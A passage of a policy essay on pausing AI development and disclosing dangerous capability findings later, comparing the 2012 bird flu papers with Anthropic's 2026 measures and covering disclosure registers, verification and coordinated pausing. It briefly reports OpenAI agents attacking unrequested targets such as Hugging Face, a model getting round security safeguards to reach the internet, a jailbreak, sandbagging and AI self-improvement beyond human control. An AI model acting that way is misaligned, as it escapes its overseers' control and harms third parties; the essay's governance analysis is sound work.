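Manion suggested spreading the work across a network of national coordinators and noted that CERT/CC already shares some reports with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. A developer could give each coordinator the warning its country's defenders need, and share the most dangerous details with only one or two testing institutes. This would limit how much information a determined government could misuse, though it would not prevent misuse.

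Developers have a different fear, that a government will use their evidence against them. Events around Fable 5 made this more plausible. On 12 June 2026, days after the model's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, which ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirms it did.

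The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company examined a demonstration, which it said had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Access returned on 30 June after an agreement with the government. Hersman describes both sides as making up rules as they went, without an agreed set of facts.

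The case shows that a government can close a product on grounds that the developer cannot examine. It does not show that reporting a finding brings punishment, because nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that the company had supplied the jailbreak. A company with worrying test results may still conclude that it is safer to share less. Companies also have legal reasons to stay silent. Export control rules can make it an offence to pass on information about weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's dangers could help people suing the developer.

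Hersman would respond with firewalls that keep regulators and police from using shared information to punish a company, and with legal protection for companies that report in good faith. That protection should have limits, because if a report could never lead to action, a developer could protect itself from regulators by reporting a serious danger and then doing nothing about it. A better rule would bar officials from punishing a company for discovering and disclosing a capability, but let them stop it from releasing the model without adequate safeguards. Officials should also have to show the coordinator their evidence. In June, a coordinator both sides trusted could have run the disputed jailbreak on Fable 5 and other public models, and reported within days whether it made a difference.

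### A public record for capability findings

A capability finding needs something like a CVE record so that everyone can refer to it while its details are secret. It would not get one under the rules for software, because a developer that pauses before release may have neither a public product nor a public report.

The table shows a sample record for the hypothetical model that found forty unknown flaws while breaking into a simulated company network. Each entry could be public from the first day or, if it records a later event, as soon as that event happens.

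| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number | CAP-2027-0012 | Lets everyone refer to the same finding |
| Status | Verified, details withheld | Separates a claim from a confirmed result |
| Dates | Found 3 March, registered 5 March | Shows any delay in reporting |
| Developer and model | Developer A, unreleased model, test version 4 | Prevents confusion with later versions |
| Capability | Cyber: breaks into company networks without human help | States the domain without the method |
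| Severity | 7 successes in 10 attempts at a task that takes a specialist about 20 hours | Allows comparison with people and other models |
| Test conditions | Safeguards off, standard hacking tools, no human hints | Shows what the score depends on |
| Verification | A government institute repeated the test on 20 March: 6 successes in 10 | Names who checked, and what they found |
| Response | Release paused, internal use limited to security staff | Makes clear which kind of pause is in force |
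| Defenders informed | Vendors of all forty products, cyber agencies in four countries | Lets others see who is missing |
| Other models | No match known, next check 5 April | Shows whether secrecy still protects anyone |
| Withheld material | Forty exploits, elicitation method, full transcripts | Makes the developer justify each part separately |
| Fingerprints | A separate hash for each withheld document | Lets readers check each document when it appears |
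| Release condition | Exploits 30 days after each patch, everything else reviewed by 3 July | Gives outsiders a date to hold the developer to |
| History | Every change, with its date and reason | Keeps withdrawn and corrected claims visible |

The coordinator, not the developer, should assign the numbers, because the developer already controls nearly everything else. The developer would register a finding within 72 hours of pausing, and the record would stay public even if later tests proved the finding wrong. A withdrawn record would do the developer little harm if other companies' mistakes were equally visible.

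Deciding what counts as one finding would be harder for AI capabilities than for software flaws. A CVE number identifies one particular flaw, and fixing that flaw resolves the entry. Two companies' models may share no code and still both be able to break into a network, and each may improve with the next version. The simplest solution is to keep a separate record for each model, with a common label for the capability. Readers could then see, for example, that a second developer reached the same level four months after the first, and the coordinator could use such dates to decide how long the next developer may withhold its evidence.

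Thieves could also use a public register to learn which company has a model worth stealing. Most cyber findings would reveal little new, since it is widely known which developers lead the field. If a small company's model has a rare biological capability, the coordinator could withhold the company's name until the company's security is adequate, and publish a deadline for naming it.

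## Two pauses and the evidence behind them: bird flu research in 2012 and Anthropic in 2026

In January 2012, flu researchers halted a line of experiments while officials debated whether two of their papers were too dangerous to print in full. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and held back new releases. Both pauses were voluntary and publicly announced. The 2012 dispute concerned a hazardous result that outsiders had already examined, whereas Anthropic gave no specific finding as its reason for delaying training.

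### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that more than half of those known to have caught it died. The true death rate may be lower, because people with mild infections may never see a doctor. The virus hardly ever spread between people, and in 2011 scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily. Two teams then altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*.

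The finding's existence was public before any security review. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* records that Fouchier presented it at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the US health department, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no power to stop publication, but its members held security clearances and could read the papers in full. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals print the conclusions without the methods. Only people who needed the methods for their work would receive them. The journals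 and the authors agreed, although *Science* wanted the government to produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the methods to responsible scientists who asked for them.

A month later, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) reproduces the announcement from *Nature*. The pause covered any research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, and experiments with the live strains that already did. The researchers defended their work as safe and important, but said they wanted time to resolve the problems it had raised.

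| Date | The papers | The research |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2011 | The US government asks both journals to leave out the methods | Continues |
| 20 January 2012 | Methods withheld | Researchers announce a 60-day pause |
| February 2012 | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting calls for full publication | Paused |
| 30 March 2012 | The NSABB reverses its advice | Paused, beyond the original 60 days |
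| 2 May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper | Paused |
| Week before 26 June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper | Paused |
| 9 October 2012 | Both papers public | Fouchier, Kawaoka and a colleague call for an end to the pause |
| January 2013 | Both papers public | Researchers end the pause |

The researchers stopped the experiments, and the government and the journals withheld the methods. Neither decision depended on the other. The researchers had not promised to wait until the methods were public before resuming their work, and the board did not name an event after which the journals could publish the methods.

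### Why nobody could share the methods selectively

For the plan to work, somebody had to decide who counted as a responsible scientist, send those people the details and keep them from everyone else. Nobody had set this up before the board gave its advice. The US government then looked for a secure way to share the details but had not found one by the board's March meeting, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international channel for the details and no agency was willing to run one.

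The channel had to be international because health officials in the countries where H5N1 circulates needed to know which changes to look for. The board worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information that could protect their people, and might then cooperate less on preparing for a pandemic. Laws on sending sensitive information abroad were another obstacle. Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, recalls in *H5N1* (2014) that the Dutch government invoked European export-control laws before the board reviewed the revised papers.

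Secrecy also made it harder for the board to defend its advice. Ehrlich describes inaccurate leaks and commentary by people who had not read the manuscripts. Members could not correct the errors without breaking confidentiality.

*Science* made a reasonable demand that responsible scientists get access to the methods, but this would have been hard to reconcile with keeping them secret. A broad definition of a responsible scientist could have given access to hundreds of people, any of whom might leak the details, while a narrow one would have excluded people who could use them to protect the public. IBBIS later made tiered access work for the Paraphrase data, with rules and funding in place when the paper appeared. In 2012, officials tried to write the rules while two finished papers were on hold and scientists argued about them in public.

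### The case for and against printing everything

In a letter from the WHO meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Days later the US government asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers. One author explained to the board that the altered virus spread through the air between ferrets but killed them only when researchers put it directly into their airways. The board also received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature.

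The board then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's methods, data and conclusions after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the specific mutations could help health agencies monitor viruses in animals, judge which strains were most dangerous and choose vaccines to stockpile. Kawaoka told *Nature*, in an article Scientific American republished as *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the board had come to understand how few changes separated circulating viruses from ones that could spread through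 the air.

The six dissenters believed Fouchier's virus was still about as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, and that his paper would directly help somebody misuse it. They doubted health agencies would benefit soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, so officials who focused on the laboratory mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

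Both sides had read the same manuscripts and questioned the same authors. The board later acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Outside the board, Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, argued that the teams should never have done the experiments, and that researchers had shown they would not regulate themselves in the public interest.

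The failure of selective sharing may have influenced the vote, but it is hard to tell how much. Officially, the board changed its advice because the danger looked smaller and the benefits larger. Berns thought that the lack of a channel for selective sharing also mattered. Kawaoka's paper would probably have appeared in full even with such a channel, since the vote was unanimous. But if four members had changed sides on Fouchier's paper, a majority would have opposed publication, so a working channel might have changed that result.

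The methods came out because most of the board no longer thought them dangerous enough to withhold, and because nobody had found a way to share them privately. Kawaoka's had stayed secret for 134 days after the government's request. No new treatment or vaccine prompted the release. In November 2012, after both papers were public, the board wrote that it might be appropriate to delay some findings until countermeasures were widely available, and judged that the countermeasures for H5N1 were still inadequate for a widespread emergency.

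### How the experiments resumed

The researchers extended the pause so that governments could review laboratory safety and security. By October some countries had finished and others nearly had, according to *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012). The reviews reached different conclusions. A Dutch commission considered the original safety conditions at Fouchier's laboratory adequate, while Canada's health agency required its highest level of containment for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people.

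Forty researchers ended the pause in January 2013 with a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They argued that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying it outweighed the risks. The US health department published its rules for funding such work on 21 February. One condition was that researchers should expect to share the results widely. This moved the decision about publication to before the experiment, when a different experiment was still possible.

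The US government set a clearer condition for ending a later pause of its own, but no deadline for meeting it. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it stopped funding some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses until it had adopted a new policy. Agencies could exempt urgently needed work. Epstein's timeline dates the health department's new framework to December 2017, more than three years later.

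### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's measures in the second of two essays on slowing AI development. He rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. The table lists the three main measures separately. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of data. Misuse classifiers are filters that detect requests for harmful help.

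| Measure | Reason given | Evidence given | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January | Time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) | No specific finding | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| General release of new frontier models paused | Misuse classifiers are not good enough for more capable models | Anthropic's conclusion that they fall below its standard, without scores | The classifiers improve enough |
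| Trial wait of 14 days before a new frontier model is used for capabilities research | A first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human control | A general argument about that danger | 14 days pass after training |

Some news reports treated the first two measures as one. For instance, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. The six weeks apply to pretraining, and Amodei gave no end date for the pause on releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that pause separately. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring.

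Amodei said the training delay was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Strictly, this does not rule out a worrying test result, since a capability found in a test is not an incident. But he announced no such result and described the delay as a precaution to meet a higher standard. He did not say what the standard required or how far short of it the company had fallen.

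Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. METR supplied outside evidence for the first reason in November, after Anthropic let it review internal data and interview staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These are good reasons to slow down in general, but they do not explain why the delay should last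 six weeks or what Anthropic needed to finish in that time.

Anthropic had a more specific reason for the pause on releases, because it had tested a safeguard and judged it too weak. Of the measures, this one most resembles a software vendor holding back a product with a known flaw. The company could safely publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed while withholding the wording that got past them. Amodei's statement about the classifiers included no such figures and no date for publishing them.

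The 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, so it doesn't need a hidden finding to justify it. To check that the wait was observed, an outsider would need to know when training finished and when staff first used the model for capabilities research. The embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture should be able to find out both dates.

### What people made of the measures

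The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the announcement but thought the training delay would achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reported that the group had used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and that this was probably a slight underestimate. By this estimate, at least nine-tenths of the six-week delay would make no difference. The main reason is probably that research continues during the delay. If staff spend the six weeks finding better ways to train a model, the run that starts in January can recover much of the lost time.

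Lifland expected the shorter wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period when AI takes over its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The wait has this effect because it applies to each new model, while Anthropic has announced only one delay to pretraining. All of these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

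The training delay could still be useful even if Lifland's estimate of two to three days is right and capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Anthropic said it aimed to make the weights harder to steal and the next model better aligned, and six weeks of security work could make some progress. The company said it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But if Lifland's estimate is right, the delay would give the rest of the world little extra time to prepare.

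Lifland also disagreed with Amodei about the larger plan. He thought making the risks very small would take many years and an agreement with China, and he wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible to open negotiations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei had asserted without argument that careful companies could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz supported some of the proposed legislation but considered even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate".

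Other readers questioned whether Anthropic was giving anything up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried about the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. However, the company had been listed for only eleven days, and one day's trading is poor evidence of how the delay will affect it.

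Some people had another possible explanation for the delay, because over the weekend before the announcement there were rumours in the industry that Anthropic had used AI to make a major breakthrough against encryption. Nolan reported that the company had not confirmed this and that some experts thought the claims overblown. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, Anthropic said on 1 December that it had found a way to undo one type of encryption meant to resist even quantum computers, but that this had no practical consequences for today's security systems. No public evidence connects this result to the training delay. However, people who had heard the rumour had an obvious reason to suspect a connection, and Amodei's essay offered no other finding to explain the timing.

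### A finding in 2012 and a precaution in 2026

The bird flu dispute shows how much outsiders can contribute when they have the evidence. The NSABB could question the researchers, compare the papers with other data and change its mind. It learned that the virus was less lethal in ferrets than the first public descriptions had suggested. Six members still disagreed, but they could say which part of the evidence worried them. Nobody can review Anthropic's training delay in this way, because there is no finding to examine.

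A precaution can be sensible without a hidden finding behind it, just as a laboratory can sensibly repair its locks before handling a dangerous virus even if no one has broken in. If Anthropic's pause was this kind of precaution, the company could publish an account in January of the security and alignment standards it had set, which of them it had met, and what an embedded evaluator had confirmed. It would have to keep some security details secret, but it could still explain why training was safe to start.

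The incentives also differed. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, as scientists usually do, and two leading journals were ready to print their papers. The pressure for secrecy came from outside. A developer that withholds evidence about its own model may be content to keep it secret, and no journal is waiting to print it. The publication of the bird flu methods within months is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer would publish without a deadline.

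The 2012 pause was easier to sustain because it included many of the leading researchers in the field, so those who stopped were less likely to lose ground to a rival. It lasted about a year. Anthropic acted alone and chose a pause of weeks. A joint pause among AI developers could last longer for the same reason, although they, unlike the bird flu researchers, have investors and would have billions of dollars of computing equipment sitting idle.

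An AI case from two months earlier is closer to the bird flu dispute in one respect, because a specific, publicly known event led to the pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. As with other evidence of dangerous behaviour, most of the details could be published immediately.

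None of these cases is a full test of pausing over a dangerous capability, withholding the evidence and publishing it once a stated condition is met. The bird flu researchers paused after their alarming result was known, and the journals published it without waiting for a countermeasure. Anthropic's training delay didn't involve a withheld finding. The company's pause on releases could come closer if it publishes the classifiers' failure rates when it resumes releasing models.

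## The argument for pausing now and publishing the evidence later

No real case has fully tested pausing first and publishing the evidence later, so the case for doing so rests on an argument with six premises:

1. Some of the triggering evidence would be dangerous to publish at once.
2. The developer can safely state a useful part of it.
3. Someone independent can check the rest.
4. The hazard will fall within a foreseeable time.
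5. The developer will publish when it said it would.
6. Governments, rivals or the public will respond before they see everything.

If all six premises are true, an early notice with a binding promise of later evidence is better than silence, because people can start preparing sooner. It is also better than full publication, because attackers learn less while defences are weak. If any premise is false, a different policy would be better. For example, if nothing in the evidence is dangerous, the developer should publish all of it immediately.

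### Google's withheld quantum circuits

Google tried something similar in 2026 with a finding about quantum computers, which could do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines. A large enough one could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems, but nobody has built one that large yet. On 31 March, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that such an attack would take a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, or about a twentieth as many as earlier estimates. Google withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack, and cited coordinated disclosure as a precedent.

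To support the claim, Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Google ran a public checking program that tested each of its secret circuits on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and the most resource-intensive operations, called Toffoli gates. The proof shows that the program produced those results. Unlike a hash commitment, which shows only that somebody holds a particular document, this proof also shows something about what the document contains.

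Google's circuits stayed secret for two months. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave a design that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney, who had found the improvement behind Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, because he and his colleagues had already published the main technique in a paper on another problem.

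Gidney now thinks researchers should simply publish such results. An announcement attracts many more people to a small field, and knowing that a solution exists sometimes helps them find it. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. According to Gidney, Google's paper led directly to a public challenge to design better circuits. By September, an open challenge described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had produced a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. Google's most compact circuit used up to 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates.

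This is a serious objection to the first two premises, because the secrecy gained little time and the notice helped others find the secret. It is strongest for results that a specialist can work out from published research. An elicitation method may be such a result, but few people can train a model to match a leading developer's. The notice was useful even though the secret got out, because organisations deciding when to replace their cryptography needed to know the resources the attack requires, not the circuits.

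*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to withhold evidence when its danger is unclear, which is that a developer can publish a withheld document later but can't take back a published one. But defenders can't recover the time they lose before they are told, so this is a reason to withhold details but a poor reason not to notify them.

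Rival AI developers may respond to a notice by trying to build the same capability. Silence can also make them race, because they may overestimate the developer's lead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites research in which a competitor that overestimates its rival spends too much on capability, which raises the risk of disaster. It also cites research in which a competitor that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. A notice could therefore slow rivals down or speed them up. An exact score at least leaves less room for exaggeration than a statement that the model is "too dangerous to release".

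### Who would believe the notice

The parts of the evidence that are safe to publish may not persuade anyone. A company can gain from seeming to have a frightening capability, which may impress investors and customers. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its pause, less than two weeks after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to the Associated Press. The rise shows that a pause need not hurt a company's share price, though it does not show that Anthropic paused to please investors.

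One way to make a claim more believable is to arrange things so that lying would harm whoever makes it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses this idea to model how a country with powerful AI could convince others that it will not abuse its advantage. The country can accept a loss immediately, accept losses over time, or make a commitment that would be harmful to break. An AI developer that pauses loses revenue both immediately and over time, but the loss is small if it can use its computers for something else. A binding date for releasing the evidence is a commitment of the third kind. If the developer has invented or exaggerated its finding, people will discover this when the documents come out.

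That still leaves months in which people have to decide whether to believe the developer, so somebody independent has to check the evidence, even if it is a mathematical proof. In April the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that appeared to beat Google's, as it explained in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Its circuit used nearly six million Toffoli gates but appeared to use none, because a bug in the checking program let Trail of Bits label the gates so that the program performed them without counting them. Google fixed the program, and the bug did not affect Google's scientific claims.

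Trail of Bits could find the bug because Google had published the checking program. An AI developer can similarly publish how it scores a test while withholding the model's answers. But judging whether a model's advice would help make a pathogen is harder than counting gates with a program, and it requires specialists who can read the answers and question the model themselves.

Such specialists are available for some findings. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a forum post about OpenAI's safety framework, lists SecureBio and CAISI as outside checkers for biology, and Irregular, CAISI and AISI for cyber. Apollo checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The post names no checker for AI that improves itself, although this was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down. Where no outsider can check a finding even in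 confidence, the developer should claim less, for instance that its tests did not rule out a capability.

### Hazards that last and embargoes that grow

Some hazards never diminish, and others diminish only for some of the people at risk. Google's circuits will become less dangerous as organisations adopt cryptography that resists quantum computers, and Google aims to make its own switch by 2029. But someone has to move each cryptocurrency holding to the new system, which is impossible for coins whose owners have died or lost their passwords. If Google had promised to publish once every coin was safe, it would never have had to publish.

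The fourth premise is true of most software exploits, often true of test results, and false of some biological procedures. Each part of the evidence therefore needs its own release condition, or only a review date if it may never become safe to publish.

A developer can also keep extending an embargo after the material has become safe to publish. Each extension may sound reasonable because one more month of secrecy rarely looks dangerous, and publication would often embarrass the people who decide. Findings on Anthropic's public ledger passed their deadlines without explanation even though outsiders were watching the dates.

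Wasil and colleagues proposed that AI companies keep sensitive findings in private repositories that record when each document arrived. They also wanted review boards drawn from a company's safety and security teams to examine publication decisions. The repository would show what the company knew and when, but its own staff would still control the release. A stronger arrangement would put the documents outside the company's control.

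The developer could encrypt the documents, give copies to three outside trustees, and divide the key so that any two trustees can open them but one alone cannot. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, draws the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives each trustee one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two trustees can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses x = 0 at 7. A trustee with only one point could draw a line from it to any number, and so learns nothing about the key. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock.)

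No single careless or dishonest trustee could then leak the evidence or block its release. Publication would no longer depend on trusting the developer, which makes the fifth premise much more likely to hold. The developer would have to accept these terms before it found anything, because a company that already has an embarrassing result has little reason to sign them.

### Whether anyone acts in time

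A legislature may vote, or a rival may start training a model, within weeks of a notice. Evidence published four months later would come too late to inform either decision. Some officials may not respond to a notice at all. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

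Formal models of AI races also suggest that bad news may change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself. Competitors would expect greater damage, but if the winner takes nearly everything, each would still want to move first. The disaster can speed up the race if each competitor thinks it is better placed than its rival. The race would slow only if the disaster led governments to change what competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them pay for the harm they cause.

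*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines warnings between developers by modeling two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Even if a warning is true, the lab that receives it may suspect the sender of exaggerating the danger to slow a competitor down.

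The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that something stays in its old state after conditions have changed. The labs fear losing their position, so they set the level of risk at which they would act too high for any warning to reach it. Suppose each lab would start the safety project at a 10% risk of disaster if it knew the other would too. Alone, each waits for 60%. If the evidence points to 40%, both carry on, although both would prefer to stop together. (These numbers are invented.)

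The second result is that a lab's rival may stop trusting shared evidence if the lab shares only the evidence that makes a danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a lab runs 100 tests. In 20 it finds a real danger, and it always issues a warning. In the other 80 it finds nothing, but it bluffs with a warning after half of them because its rival can't check. The rival hears 60 warnings, 20 of them real, and should give each one a 33% chance of being true. Now suppose the rival will soon be able to run the same tests. Bluffing becomes risky, so the lab does it only 4 times. The rival hears 24 warnings, 20 of them real, and should give each one an 83% chance of being true.

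A developer's warning is hardest for rivals to check when the developer has the best reason to withhold the evidence. Secrecy protects people most when rivals are far behind, but those rivals cannot check the warning. A rival that can nearly verify it probably has a model almost as strong, so attackers may soon have other ways to get the capability, and secrecy will not protect anyone for long. The leading US developers can probably check each other's warnings more easily, because their models are so close in capability. According to Amodei's essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym, they are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

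A long lead delays rivals' checks of a developer's claim, but the developer can partly make up for this by publishing the test and withholding the answers, so that rivals can run it as soon as their models are strong enough. A government institute can verify the result much sooner because it can test the developer's own model. The notice should also include evidence that makes the danger look smaller, such as failed attempts, so that rivals have less reason to suspect selective disclosure. A binding date for publishing the evidence discourages bluffing in the same way as a rival's test, though less strongly because it is further off.

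None of this lowers a threshold that is too high. Even a rival that fully believes the warning may carry on for fear of falling behind. Defenders don't face that conflict. A software vendor that receives a working exploit for its product has a good reason to write a patch, whatever it thinks of the developer's motives, and a health agency can examine the evidence confidentially. The sixth premise is therefore fairly likely to hold for defenders, less likely for the public, and least likely for rivals.

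### Coordinated pausing

Rivals might respond if they had agreed in advance what to do. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed this when tests for dangerous capabilities were still new. They cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AI labs should pause development after detecting a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Someone tests the leading models for dangerous capabilities.
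2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The first developer secures and studies the model, and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this.

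| Version | Who tests | How other developers find out | What makes them pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Public announcement | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The developer tells them | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells them | Agreements with the auditor | The auditor |
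| Law | An outside auditor | A regulator tells them | Fines and other legal powers | The regulator |

They thought the shared auditor offered the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and wanted legal requirements eventually. An auditor that every developer has already accepted would also reduce the distrust between rivals in the ICML model, because they would not have to take each other's word. Agreed test thresholds could help developers out of the hysteresis trap, since none would have to decide alone to stop.

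Coordinated pausing specifies who else must stop but, unlike staged disclosure, sets no date for publishing the evidence that triggered the pause. Developers might even publish less during the pause. A company could pause under these rules, resume with the auditor's permission, and never publish the original result.

A release date would help with two problems that Alaga and Schuett identified. The first is that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. They suggested transparent tests and whistleblower protection to deter this. A promise to publish the evidence later would make it riskier still. They also worried that repeated warnings might lead people to ignore a justified one. If developers published the evidence behind earlier warnings, people could distinguish a sensible precaution from a false alarm.

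An agreement between developers to pause might also break US and EU competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers make separate commitments, or communicate through an auditor or regulator. A developer that pauses alone and publishes a notice avoids most of this problem, but its rivals are free to continue.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when two companies would keep to a slower pace. Suppose progress at full speed raises a company's profits by 40% a year, a rival's lowers them by 20%, and pacing means working at half speed. If racing carries less than a 10% yearly risk of disaster, joint pacing fails because each company gains too much by racing. At 20% or more, it can hold even if cheating takes a long time to detect. Between 10% and 20%, it can hold only if each company would discover the other's cheating quickly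 enough. Embedded evaluators could speed up that discovery. Even a high risk doesn't guarantee joint pacing, because racing together is also a stable outcome in this model at every level of risk.

In this model, the perceived risk determines whether companies can cooperate. For example, a confirmed finding could raise a rival's estimate of the risk from 8% to 15% and make a joint slowdown possible, while an unconfirmed finding might leave the estimate unchanged.

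Alaga and Schuett's assumptions about China are out of date. They thought a pause would not let Chinese companies meaningfully catch up, partly because export controls limited those companies' access to chips and partly because those companies had less incentive to build leading language models. Now that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has nearly matched Mythos Preview, US companies could lose much of their lead in a pause of several months that excluded Chinese developers.

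An international agreement would need checks that a contract between US companies does not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies secret data centres as the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most AI research and a hidden project needs few human experts. It describes whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as probably the most effective way to find such projects, but leaves open how easy verification would be.

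In November 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* proposed ways for rival labs to coordinate on safety research. A year later, Amodei called for laws that would block a model's training or deployment if it reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. This resembles the legal version of coordinated pausing. According to Lotz, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

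### One finding from day 0 to the final date

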